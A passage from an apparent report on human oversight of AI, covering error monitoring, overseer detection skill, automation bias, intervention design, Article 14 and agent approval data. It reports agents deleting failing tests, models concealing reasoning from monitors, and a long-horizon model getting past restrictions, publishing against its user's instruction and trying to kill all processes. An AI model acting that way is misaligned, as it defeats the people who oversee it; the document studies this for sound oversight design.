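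The chart's settings involve a trade-off between false alarms and slow detection. With 100 scans a day and errors that occur independently, this chart would raise a false alarm about once every two months. Raising the threshold to 10 points would make false alarms much rarer but delay the average alarm from day 4 to day 7. An increase in the error rate from 5% to 6% would not build up on average, because it is smaller than k, although it means a fifth more errors. The right balance also depends on how staff respond to repeated false alarms.

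The two tests complement each other because the hospital can calculate the PSI as soon as the scans arrive, while the CUSUM takes longer but measures the errors themselves. A high PSI is a reason to check more cases. The override rate is quicker to obtain than the error rate but is not a reliable substitute for it, because overrides also fall when doctors stop checking, and that drop would look like an improvement.

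### Sampling and automated graders

The output of a language model is harder to measure, because there may be several good ways to answer a customer or complete a task. Someone has to read and judge the output, but there is too much to read all of it.

A random sample gives a fair estimate of common faults but often misses rare ones. If one conversation in 1,000 contains dangerous advice, a reviewer who reads 500 has about a 61% chance of seeing none of it, and would have to read about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one case. Organisations can improve their chances of finding rare faults by reviewing every high-risk case, such as each refund above a certain amount, along with a random sample of the rest. They then have to weight the results, because high-risk cases are over-represented in the review. Complaints and pop-up surveys are a poor substitute for sampling. One attendee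 at a NIST event expected most users to ignore pop-up surveys and the unhappy ones to answer.

Automated graders are language models that judge another model's output, and they can read far more than people can. Their errors distort the results in a predictable way. Suppose a grader detects 80% of bad answers but also flags 5% of good ones, and it flags 8% of all answers. The real share of bad answers is

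(0.08 − 0.05) ÷ (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.04

So only 4% of the answers are bad, half the grader's raw figure, and most of the answers it flagged are good. To make this correction, people must label a sample that includes answers the grader passed, because otherwise nobody will know how many bad ones it misses. The organisation should also run the grader regularly on a fixed set of labelled answers, because a vendor's update to the grader could make the measured error rate jump even though the system under review hasn't changed.

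Dai and colleagues tested how well three models, each from a different company, could read agents' logs. The models correctly identified the fault the agent had been working on in 91%, 74% and 81% of runs. They were much worse at judging whether the log itself was sound. One detected 49% of altered records and wrongly flagged 5% of unaltered ones, while another detected 85% but wrongly flagged 42%. A panel of people detected 37% of the altered records.

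The models also overestimated, by 18 to 55 percentage points, the share of their quotations that had support in the records beyond the agent's own words. A grader that reads only the agent's account may therefore give a confident verdict with little other evidence. In customer service, for example, it might accept the agent's statement that it has issued a refund. A simple program that looks for the payment in the bank's records would be a better check.

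### Summaries of use and written reasoning

Anthropic built a tool called Clio to learn what people use its model for without having staff read their conversations. A language model summarises each conversation, the software groups similar summaries, and a model then describes each group, leaving out identifying details. Analysts can see, for instance, that many people are asking for help with job applications, but they do not see groups below a minimum size.

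Leaving out small groups protects privacy but can hide rare and serious misuse. Rao and colleagues cite the Clio researchers' own description of a trade-off between privacy and detail. The summaries also can't establish what a user intended, since a request for information about poisons might come from a novelist, and they don't show what happened after the conversation ended. They can help a systemic overseer decide where to look next, but they can't replace the records needed to investigate a single case.

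Reading a model's written reasoning can provide an earlier warning. Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer or use a tool, and a second model can monitor this text as it appears. If a coding agent writes that it will make a test pass by deleting the part that fails, the monitor can raise an alarm before the agent does it. A log of tool calls would show the deletion only afterwards and might not make the reason clear.

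Monitoring a model's written reasoning works only as long as that reasoning reflects what drives the model's actions, and a model can act on something it has not written down. Training can make this worse. If developers penalise a model for suspicious reasoning, it may learn to stop writing that reasoning down while still acting the same way. Rao and colleagues quote researchers who expect developers to accept slightly weaker models or higher running costs to keep agents easy to monitor, a trade-off called a "monitorability tax".

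In September 2026 OpenAI reported that monitoring written reasoning had become less dependable for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model. An organisation that uses such a model can still treat suspicious reasoning as a warning, but should be less reassured when the monitor finds nothing. It will have to rely more on records of what the agent did, preferably ones that the agent's own software did not write.

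## How well people notice an AI system's errors

Logs and alarms reduce harm only if the people who look at them can tell a bad output from a good one. Psychologists use signal detection theory to measure this kind of skill in tasks such as hearing a quiet tone. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to overseers, who must find the inaccurate or unfair outputs among the acceptable ones.

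### Hits, false alarms and the overseer's threshold

Overseers score a hit when they flag a bad output, a miss when they let one through, and a false alarm when they flag a good output. Their hit rate is the share of bad outputs they flag, and their false-alarm rate is the share of good outputs they flag.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 outputs are bad, and an overseer has a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. The overseer flags 16 of the 20 bad outputs and 98 of the 980 good ones. Only 16 of the 114 flags, or 14%, are right, even though both rates seem respectable.

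Two things determine the rates. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well the overseer can tell bad outputs from good ones. The criterion, written c, is how suspicious an output has to look before the overseer flags it. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, gives the standard formulas:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)] ÷ 2

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the mean of a normal distribution. The overseer in the example has a d′ of 2.12 (zero would mean guessing) and a c of 0.22, which means a slight tendency to let things pass.

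Suppose the manager complains about the false alarms, and the overseer responds by flagging only 1% of good outputs. If sensitivity stays the same, the hit rate falls to 42%. The overseer raises about 10 false alarms instead of 98 but catches only 8 of the 20 bad outputs. To keep catching 16, the overseer would need a d′ of about 3.2. That takes better information or more skill, because a reminder to be careful will probably only move the criterion.

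The share of correct answers can mislead a manager comparing reviewers. Wixted describes two people in a memory test. One recognises 84% of the faces they have seen before and wrongly claims to recognise 16% of the new ones. The other scores 98% and 50%. The first gets more answers right overall, 84% against 74%, but both are equally good at telling old faces from new (d′ = 2.0) and differ only in how readily they say yes. A test of reviewers' skill therefore needs good outputs as well as planted errors. If every output contained an error, someone who flagged everything would get full marks.

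These formulas assume that suspicion follows a normal distribution with the same spread for good and bad outputs, which is often only roughly true. They also assume that each output is clearly good or bad. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, found that users' standards of correctness for an agent's work were subjective and could change, so there may be no fixed list of errors to catch.

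### What happens when errors become rarer

The next table keeps the overseer's hit rate at 80% and false-alarm rate at 10%, and changes only how often the system is wrong.

| Bad outputs in 10,000 | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1,600 | 400 | 800 | 67% |
| 200 | 160 | 40 | 980 | 14% |
| 20 | 16 | 4 | 998 | 1.6% |

The overseer in the last row is as skilled as in the first but raises about 62 false alarms for every error caught. That would give anyone good reason to start ignoring their own suspicions.

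Experiments suggest that people miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for tools among other objects on a cluttered screen, a task similar to checking luggage. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did. In later experiments, the same laboratory traced the effect to a change of criterion, not a loss of sensitivity. The participants could still see the tools, but they became quicker to decide that nothing was there.

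*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) concludes that checking a very accurate system can take more resources than checking a poor one. It also points out that total errors can rise even as the error rate falls, if the number of cases grows enough. If AI helps applicants send a review agency three times as many applications, and better screening halves the agency's error rate, harmful approvals still rise by half.

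Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that motivating people to oversee an AI system gets harder and more expensive as the system improves. For example, if a reviewer earns £5 for each error caught and errors become ten times rarer, the bonus has to rise to £50 to keep the expected reward per output read the same.

### When a person makes the results worse

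Suppose the first overseer must reverse every yes-or-no output that looks wrong. Of 1,000 outputs, 20 are wrong to begin with. The overseer misses 4 of these and reverses 98 correct outputs, leaving 102 errors. That is about five times as many as before, even though the overseer's judgement is good by most standards.

This helps to explain a result in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to improve performance when the people were better than the AI, and to reduce it when the AI was better. Results were worse for making decisions than for creating content.

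Most of these experiments tested people who were using AI advice, which isn't quite the same as overseeing a system, and they predate current agents. Later work has focused on why the losses occur. Rieger and colleagues (2025) wrote about highly reliable decision aids that lead to "suboptimal performance", and Gaube and colleagues cite this work as evidence that overseers both miss errors and introduce their own. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* also attributes the problem to how people use reliable systems, and predicts that the gap between potential and actual performance will widen as AI improves.

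A missed bleed on a scan can kill, while a false alarm may take up ten minutes of a colleague's time, but a simple count of errors weights them equally. In the example, the overseer is worth having if a miss does more than about six times as much harm as a false alarm. When only 20 outputs in 10,000 are bad, that threshold rises to about 62 times. An organisation can reduce the harm from false alarms by sending flagged outputs for a second look instead of reversing them.

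### Available, detected and interpreted

Gaube and colleagues name three preconditions for noticing a fault: the relevant information must be available, the overseer must detect it, and the overseer must interpret it correctly. In the hospital, the first condition fails if the screen doesn't show that a scan never reached the software. The second fails if a warning appears in small grey type beside a dozen others. The third fails if a doctor sees a 20% probability of bleeding and takes it as an all-clear.

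Errors are harder to notice in an agent's work because the evidence of a fault may not exist until someone looks for it. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced correct work, sometimes failed visibly, and sometimes left a silent defect. The researchers recorded participants' actions, gaze, physiological signals and self-reports. Many participants were highly confident while missing the silent defects. Some ran only generic checks, some never produced the evidence that would have exposed the defect, and others had the evidence but misread it.

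Giving people more information does not necessarily help them notice errors. In the first of three studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people missed small but important errors when the interface listed an agent's steps at length with summaries in between. The interface showed the evidence of these errors, but with too much other information around it.

### Automation bias

People overseeing an AI system may defer to it even when they have all the evidence. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* reports a randomised experiment in which more than 1,300 teachers could correct an unfairly harsh mark. They were significantly less likely to do so when they believed that an AI system had made the error. Because the experiment randomly assigned the supposed source of the mark, the difference is good evidence of deference to AI.

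A machine's answer can also change how people see a case. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which people saw an algorithm's score before making a decision. The score did not make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity in those decisions, because people anchored on the score. The book also cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when an AI system showed them a wrong answer.

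The largest test of how overseers respond to a discriminatory AI system comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions. Some received recommendations from an AI system built to be fair, and others from a generic one that discriminated. The professionals were equally likely to follow either system's recommendations, and did so in 55% of cases, according to the study's conference abstract. The fair system reduced gender bias in the final decisions but did not remove it (European Commission, 2025).

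These professionals rejected nearly half the advice, but their rejections did not distinguish the fair system from the discriminatory one, so their sensitivity to discrimination was close to zero. They may have had little chance of noticing it, because a single rejected candidate rarely reveals a pattern of discrimination. The pattern becomes visible when someone compares outcomes for many men and women, which is a job for systemic overseers because they see the totals.

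Automation bias is avoidable. Starke and Baber, in *The effect of known decision support reliability on outcome quality*, gave 36 people a financial fraud task, first alone and then with software that highlighted important sources. They told one group that the software was 100% reliable, another 90% and a third 80%, and gave the fourth no figure. Only the group told that the software was 100% reliable systematically followed it. The groups were small, but the result suggests that people keep checking if they know the software makes mistakes.

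Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, note that it is rational to turn to other work when a system almost never fails. If nothing bad happens for long enough, people can develop what psychologists call "learned carelessness". Part of the problem therefore lies in the job, and employers can't expect to solve it by hiring less gullible people.

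### Time pressure and loss of skill

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) reports a workshop study in which 12 people with grading experience oversaw an AI system that had marked students' tests. To make the time pressure realistic, each person had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or just under 15 seconds per answer. Most began by marking every answer themselves and comparing their mark with the system's, then realised they could not finish. Some switched to the answers that were easiest or most enjoyable to check, which is a poor way to find serious errors.

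The workshop had no comparison group with more time, so it's unclear how many errors the time limit caused. The workshop does show that people who aren't told what to check will each invent a method. Sterz and colleagues point out that in extreme cases, time pressure takes away people's ability to act as well as their time to think, for example when an override button is available for only a split second.

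The best-known evidence on loss of skill comes from endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight possible growths. They compared only examinations done without the software, from the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 after it.

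The doctors were experienced, so the drop is worrying. But the study compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so differences in patients or workload may explain some of the drop. The study also can't show whether the doctors lost skill or got used to waiting for the software's prompt. Either would make a doctor worse at checking the software's work or managing when it fails. Gaube and colleagues add that overseers often get no feedback on their decisions. For example, a radiologist who never hears what happened to a patient can't learn from a missed diagnosis.

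### Explanations and confidence scores

Explanations are the most popular remedy, but the evidence for them is weak. Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations had no significant effect on how well people and AI performed together. Gaube and colleagues cite a hiring experiment in which explanations did not reduce the damage from incorrect advice, though in another study correct advice with an explanation helped doctors who were not specialists in reading X-rays. In an opinion piece for The Parliament Magazine, researchers described an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation and repeated use. A briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) lists the belief that explainable AI improves oversight as a mistaken assumption.

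Redesigning an interface can change people's behaviour without improving their judgement. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface that set out a task's requirements and the AI agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not change meaningfully. The extra confidence is a drawback if it makes people stop checking for errors sooner.

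However, some display changes help people find errors. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* reports two online experiments in which people checked information that an AI system had extracted. Both the information they received beforehand and the way the screen presented the results significantly affected how well they detected errors. Designers therefore have to test each screen on the task it will be used for.

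Sterz and colleagues report that confidence scores have had inconsistent effects. They also describe a more structured method called conformal prediction, in which the system offers a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The system goes ahead if the set holds a single answer, and a person chooses if it holds several. On certain tasks, this produced more accurate decisions than letting the person choose from every possible answer. But a single answer can still be wrong, and then nobody sees the error. Rabanser and colleagues also found that the confidence agents state often fails to separate their successes from their failures.

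Sending overseers only the doubtful outputs has a similar effect to making errors more common. Suppose a filter picks 100 of the 1,000 outputs for review, including 18 of the 20 bad ones. With the same hit and false-alarm rates as before, the overseer flags about 14 bad outputs and 8 good ones, so nearly two-thirds of the flags are right. However, the other two bad outputs never reach a person. The false-alarm rate would probably also rise, because the good outputs selected are the ones that look suspicious.

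### Training, planted errors and better jobs

Planted errors have some experimental support. In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues tried several ways to stop people from missing rare targets. Most failed, but a short burst of practice with frequent targets and immediate feedback worked. When targets became rare again, people kept a better threshold for reporting them for a while. A hospital could copy this by starting each shift with a few minutes of practice on cases with known answers, as long as the planted errors resemble the ones its software makes.

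Sterz and colleagues recommend training that exposes overseers to system failures, though they note that the benefits of training have been inconsistent. They also suggest that people form their own opinion before seeing the system's answer. This partly counters anchoring, but people like the system less and lose much of the time that automation saves.

There is less evidence on rotating overseers. Bainbridge's half-hour limit is a reason to change them often, and regularly doing the task unaided should help them keep their skills. One group in Faas and colleagues' workshops wanted reminders to take breaks. Neither source shows how many more errors a rested overseer would find.

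The workshops were mainly about what makes oversight tolerable work. Participants said they felt frustrated, bored or useless, and one felt guilty about taking marks away from students. Another looked for students who would fail because of an AI error, and enjoyed the work more than the rest of the group because the goal seemed worthwhile. In a second session, the four groups designed their own interfaces on paper. Two groups chose not to make overseers accept or reject every test, so that they would not mark everything again. One of these groups also separated finding errors from fixing them.

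Faas and colleagues combined these ideas with an existing theory of job design into 12 points for designers to consider. The points include variety, a clear role, freedom to choose what to check, and contact with other overseers. Some of them conflict. Participants wanted a friendly AI character to talk to, but the researchers warn that this might increase bias. The researchers did not measure whether the new designs would help overseers catch more errors, and their sample of 12 young academics was narrow, so the list is a source of ideas to test.

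Accountability rules that require overseers to justify their decisions may make them pay closer attention. But if only overrides require a written report, Sterz and colleagues warn, overseers may let a doubtful output pass to avoid writing one. An organisation could reduce this temptation by asking for reasons for a random sample of decisions, including acceptances.

### Does requiring oversight legitimise bad systems?

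In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Ben Green used this kind of evidence to criticise the policies themselves. He reviewed 41 policy documents from around the world and argued that they require oversight that people mostly can't provide. He also argued that the requirement does harm, because it reassures the public about flawed systems that governments might otherwise have had to withdraw, and lets agencies and vendors blame the person overseeing the algorithm. Green wanted institutions to have to show, before they use an algorithm, that it is suitable and that people can oversee it.

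Madeleine Clare Elish calls an overseer who takes the blame for a system's errors a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The European Data Protection Supervisor warns that adding a person to a decision should not deflect accountability for it.

Sterz and colleagues accept much of this criticism but reply that people have caught machines' errors in some settings, so it is worth asking when oversight works. They propose four conditions, all of which must hold for an overseer to be effective. The hospital examples in the table are illustrations.

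| Condition | What it requires | How a radiologist could lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | An action that makes a real difference to the risk | The stroke team acts on the software's alert before the radiologist can cancel it |
| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge of the risk and of how to avert it | The list doesn't show which scans the software failed to analyse |
| Self-control | The ability to choose an action and carry it out | After ten hours on a night shift, the radiologist can't keep concentrating |
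| Fitting intentions | A wish to reduce the risk, with due regard for other interests | Pay depends on the number of reports, so the radiologist accepts flags unread |

Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible. A hospital that gives its radiologist no power to stop the software therefore can't fairly hold the radiologist responsible for what the software does. This answers the worry about blame in principle, though they caution that legal responsibility may work differently. *Don't blame me* (2026) suggests that overseers see responsibility in a similar way. In its experiment with a simulated drone crash, participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash than those who had one.

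The conditions do less to answer Green's main point. They cover what an overseer needs but not how much of it is enough, because Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave terms such as "sufficient" open to suit different settings. In many of the experiments above, people had the power to act and good reason to do well, but lacked epistemic access without knowing it. A hospital could use the table in good faith and wrongly conclude that its radiologists meet all four conditions, when they lack epistemic access.

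Measuring hit and false-alarm rates would be a better way than a checklist to establish how well overseers notice errors, and researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine called for the AI Act to make tests of oversight compulsory. Such tests are hard to run because a precise result requires many errors. If an overseer catches 16 of 20 bad outputs, the true hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%. To collect 100 real errors from a system that is wrong in 2 of every 1,000 cases, a hospital would have to follow about 50,000 cases. It could plant errors instead, but planting enough for a quick test would make errors more common than they are in ordinary work, and people find common errors more easily. The hospital would have to spread the planted errors over months or treat the result as the best its overseers are likely to do.

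## Ways to approve, override and stop a system

An overseer who notices a fault must still act before it causes harm. Gaube and colleagues name two preconditions for a successful intervention. The overseer must be able to act, which takes authority, skill, willingness, a correct understanding of the situation and coordination with anyone who shares the job. The action must also be feasible, meaning it is available, addresses the risk, and has acceptable costs and side effects at that moment.

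To stop a system, staff need both the authority to switch it off and another way to do its work, and a hospital may provide only one of these. A radiologist on the night shift may see that the scan reader is marking every scan from one machine as urgent, but only a manager who works days is allowed to switch the reader off. Another hospital may give the radiologist that authority but have no other way to sort the queue. Gaube and colleagues also analysed a hiring system with two official overseers and found a risk that neither would take responsibility. An organisation can reduce that risk by naming which overseer acts first.

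### Seven interventions in order of reach

The narrowest intervention affects a single action, and the widest ends the use of the whole system.

| Intervention | Who can use it | What it needs beforehand | What it cannot repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve or refuse one action | The user | Software that waits before acting and shows what the action will affect | Anything the agent has already done |
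| Correct an output | The person who works with it, such as the radiologist | The evidence behind the output, and time before anyone relies on it | The same error in other cases |
| Narrow permissions | The account's owner or an administrator | A separate account for the agent, with permissions that someone can remove one at a time | The loss of data that the agent has already sent out |
| Fall back to a simpler system or a person | The manager of the service | A fallback that works, and staff who are in practice | Cases that went wrong before the switch |
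| Undo | The user, an engineer, or an outside party such as a bank | Saved earlier versions and a record of each change | What other people have learned or done in the meantime |
| Suspend | A safety team, or software acting for it | A way to halt without leaving work half done, and a list of people to tell | The effects of earlier actions, and the backlog that builds up |
| Withdraw | Senior managers, the provider or a regulator | Evidence that the system is unfit, and a replacement | Harm to people it has already affected, whom the organisation still has to find |

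A narrow intervention can be more effective than a broad one if it comes earlier. For example, refusing an agent's mistaken payment prevents a loss that withdrawing the agent a week later would not reverse.

Limiting an agent's permissions in advance works even if nobody notices a fault. An agent that may save emails but not send them can't leak a document by email, even if it misreads a request or follows instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page. The organisation has to give the agent its own account first, because an agent that works through its user's account has all the user's permissions, and an administrator may be unable to remove them without locking the user out.

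A fallback needs enough capacity. If a bank's chatbot answers 500 customers an hour and its ten clerks can each answer ten, switching off the chatbot leaves 400 customers waiting after the first hour. The bank could instead fall back to a simple menu that handles balance enquiries and sends only reports of fraud to the clerks. The clerks also need to have kept up their skills, which is the difficulty Bainbridge described.

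Some actions are easier to undo than others. An engineer can restore the old version of a file, but a bank that refunds a wrong payment can't recover the flat its customer lost by missing the deposit. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that only 0.8% of agents' actions, such as sending an email to a customer, are irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes 200 actions would take one or two irreversible ones on average. Anthropic's model Claude made the estimate by assessing nearly a million actions individually, so it doesn't account for the combined effects of a series of actions.

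### When a person is too slow

Gaube and colleagues note that the delay between the first sign of trouble and the failure limits what an overseer can do. An intervention prevents the harm only if

time to detect + time to decide + time to act < time to harm

Suppose an alert takes 10 seconds to appear, a person needs 60 seconds to read it and decide, and revoking the agent's access takes another 20. An agent that acts every 5 seconds will take 18 more actions in those 90 seconds. That is soon enough to limit damage that builds up over a hundred actions, but too late if the third action deletes the customer database.

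The 60 seconds apply only if somebody is at the screen. If the person is in a meeting and responds after ten minutes, the agent will have taken 126 actions. If the alert arrives at the start of an eight-hour night, the agent will have taken more than 5,700 by the end of it. Anthropic found that the median turn in Claude Code, from when the agent starts work to when it stops, lasted about 45 seconds, so a person who takes 90 seconds to respond would usually find the work already finished.

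Training people to react faster won't close gaps of this size. When harm is irreversible and can happen within the response time, an automatic limit has to act first. In this example, designers could limit the damage in several ways:

- An alert that revokes access without waiting for a decision takes 30 seconds in all, which cuts the 18 actions to 6.
- Slowing the agent to one action every 45 seconds cuts them to 2.
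- If each action can pay out up to £50, 18 actions can cost £900. A total limit of £200 stops the agent after four full payments.
- Holding every payment for two minutes gives the person 30 seconds to spare.
- A check that runs before each action can stop the first harmful one, if it recognises it.

Automatic limits also block legitimate work. A spending limit can't distinguish an unusual purchase from a mistaken one, so letting a person decide is often better when harm is slow or easy to reverse.

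Someone still has to set the £200 limit, based on how much the organisation can afford to lose. After the agent reaches the limit, someone has to find out what happened, repair what they can, and decide whether the agent may continue. People also have to watch for harm that a spending limit doesn't cover, such as the agent sending insulting emails.

### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act requires some of these interventions for high-risk systems. The current text has five paragraphs and is on the European Commission's *Article 14* page.

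| Provision | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Paragraph 1 | The system's design, including its interface, must let people oversee it effectively while it is in use |
| Paragraph 2 | Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, in the intended use and in reasonably foreseeable misuse |
| Paragraph 3 | Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The provider builds them in where technically feasible, identifies measures for the deployer to carry out, or does both |
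| Paragraph 4(a) | Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions |
| Paragraph 4(b) | They must be able to stay aware of automation bias |
| Paragraph 4(c) | They must be able to interpret the output correctly |
| Paragraph 4(d) | They must be able to decide not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output |
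| Paragraph 4(e) | They must be able to intervene, or to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state |
| Paragraph 5 | In remote biometric identification, the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it |

Paragraph 4 applies "as appropriate and proportionate", so a provider could argue that its system doesn't need every item in full. The two-person check in paragraph 5 has a larger exception. The check does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law, although a false match in these fields can deprive someone of their liberty.

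Points (d) and (e) of Article 14 cover refusing, correcting and suspending. The article doesn't mention narrowing a system's permissions. Reversing an output may not undo its effects. For example, a bank can reverse a wrongful loan refusal after the applicant has lost the house they wanted to buy. Point (e) also sets no response time, though a regulator could argue that a stop button too slow to prevent harm fails the general requirement of effective oversight.

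Stopping a system in a "safe state" requires more than a button. An agent that halts after taking money from one account but before paying it into another has stopped in an unsafe state, so its designers need to make it finish or cancel the transfer before it stops.

These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them for many high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. These include systems used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the duties start on 2 August 2028, the last main date in the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The hospital's scan reader would probably be in this later group.

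### What a high approval rate shows

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Claude Code users accepted 93% of requests for permission to take single actions. Anthropic's August 2026 figure was 97%, which the company took as a sign that many users were approving by reflex.

The approval rate alone can't establish that. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer who refuses only that command approves 99.9% of requests, while someone who never reads them approves 100%. Whether a user who approves 97% is careful depends on which 3% they refuse. The rate also covers only the requests that still appear. About 62% of users had at some point turned off requests or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with requests turned off.

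At a 97% approval rate, users refuse about one request in 33, so the requests seldom change what the agent does. This makes it easy for users to form a habit of approving.

Planting a dangerous command tests attention more directly. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused about 17% of the planted commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the two rates come from different people, and those who had answered 50 requests may have worked faster from the start. Fatigue is a plausible cause of the drop but may not explain all of it.

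Judging by the same data, a person would add little to the automated check that Anthropic compared with the testers. The check missed 116 of the 1,053 commands, and the testers refused only 6 of those, or 5%. They would have refused about 16 if the two had failed independently. Like other backups, the testers did worse on the cases that the first check had missed.

Anthropic also measured how Claude Code users' oversight changes with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved every action automatically in about 20% of sessions, and this share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. New users interrupted the agent in 5% of turns and more experienced users in about 9%. Calvano, Curci and colleagues (2025), in *Building Symbiotic Artificial Intelligence*, use "human-in-the-loop" for people who take part in each decision and "human-on-the-loop" for those who supervise and step in when necessary.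 Claude Code users seem to move from the first role to the second.

Anthropic interprets the interruptions as a sign of active monitoring, but users may also interrupt more often just because an agent that doesn't stop for approval gives them more opportunities to do so. Users most commonly interrupted to correct the agent or give it missing technical information (32% of cases). Another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. None of the common reasons Anthropic lists is specifically about preventing harm, so a rising interruption rate is weak evidence of whether users would catch a dangerous action.

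In August 2026 Anthropic began to make auto mode, its automated check on an agent's actions, the default for most individual and team subscribers. The agent can read files, and edit them within the project, without a check. Other actions pass through a quick filter, and a slower one re-examines whatever the first one flags. On 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, the quick filter alone would have blocked 8.5%, and the two together blocked 0.4%. Adding the second filter also let through a larger number of dangerous actions than the quick filter alone. The pair missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user authorised, and with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks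 the agent to tidy up some proposed changes has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

When auto mode blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it has to ask a person, and if nobody is there, the run ends. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* claims that the agent now works nine times longer between interruptions. People may read a rare request more carefully, but they also have much more of the agent's work to review before they can judge it.

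Evidence from real use also favours auto mode, though less conclusively. Anthropic looked at sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the sessions, and the two groups of users may have given the agent different kinds of work.

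Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI agents, accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but he wants more independent tests. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm, so he relies less on a person or a classifier to notice danger.

### Pausing and restoring a long-horizon model

A reviewer who approves actions one at a time may not see that together they lead to a harmful result, because each can look acceptable on its own. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes this problem in a general-purpose model built to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI had given its own staff limited, monitored access to the model. Earlier models would stop at a restriction and report back, but this one often kept trying and sometimes found a way past. OpenAI paused access because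 its existing tests had not revealed this behaviour.

Pausing was probably easier because the model was still in limited internal use and no customers depended on it. But the pause could not undo what the model had already done. In one test, the model's user told it to share its results only inside the company, while entrants to a public programming contest were instructed to publish theirs. The model published its results. OpenAI quickly closed the public post, but other contestants had already read it, and six later record entries cite it, including one by another company's model.

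OpenAI turned the failures into new tests. It found that its models retained instructions less well on long runs, and trained this one to retain them. It also gave users a better view of what the model had done in each session. The main new safeguard was a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions for signs that the model is getting round a limit or a user's instruction. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who examines it and lets the model continue if the alarm was false.

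With this arrangement, the time condition largely no longer depends on how fast the user reacts. Once the session has stopped, the agent does nothing more while the user decides, whether that takes a minute or an hour. The monitor still has to detect the problem in time, and users could become as used to dismissing its alarms as they are to approving commands. OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious and has since tuned it to interrupt less often.

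OpenAI tested the safeguards by replaying a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited internal access, and on 20 July 2026 it reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since.

OpenAI gave no figures for how many actions the monitor caught or how often it raised a false alarm. The model also may not have repeated its earlier behaviour in the replays, so some of the improvement could be chance. The severity ratings are OpenAI's own, and at least one is debatable. In that case, the model issued a command to stop every process it had permission to stop on the machine it was using. The command timed out before it ran and did no damage, but a reviewer who judged the attempt instead of the outcome might have rated it more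 serious.

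## Incident reports, safety culture and outside audits

OpenAI could turn its long-horizon model's failures into new tests because its staff noticed them and had the authority to pause the model. In most organisations, the person who sees a failure can't redesign the system and has to report it to someone who can.

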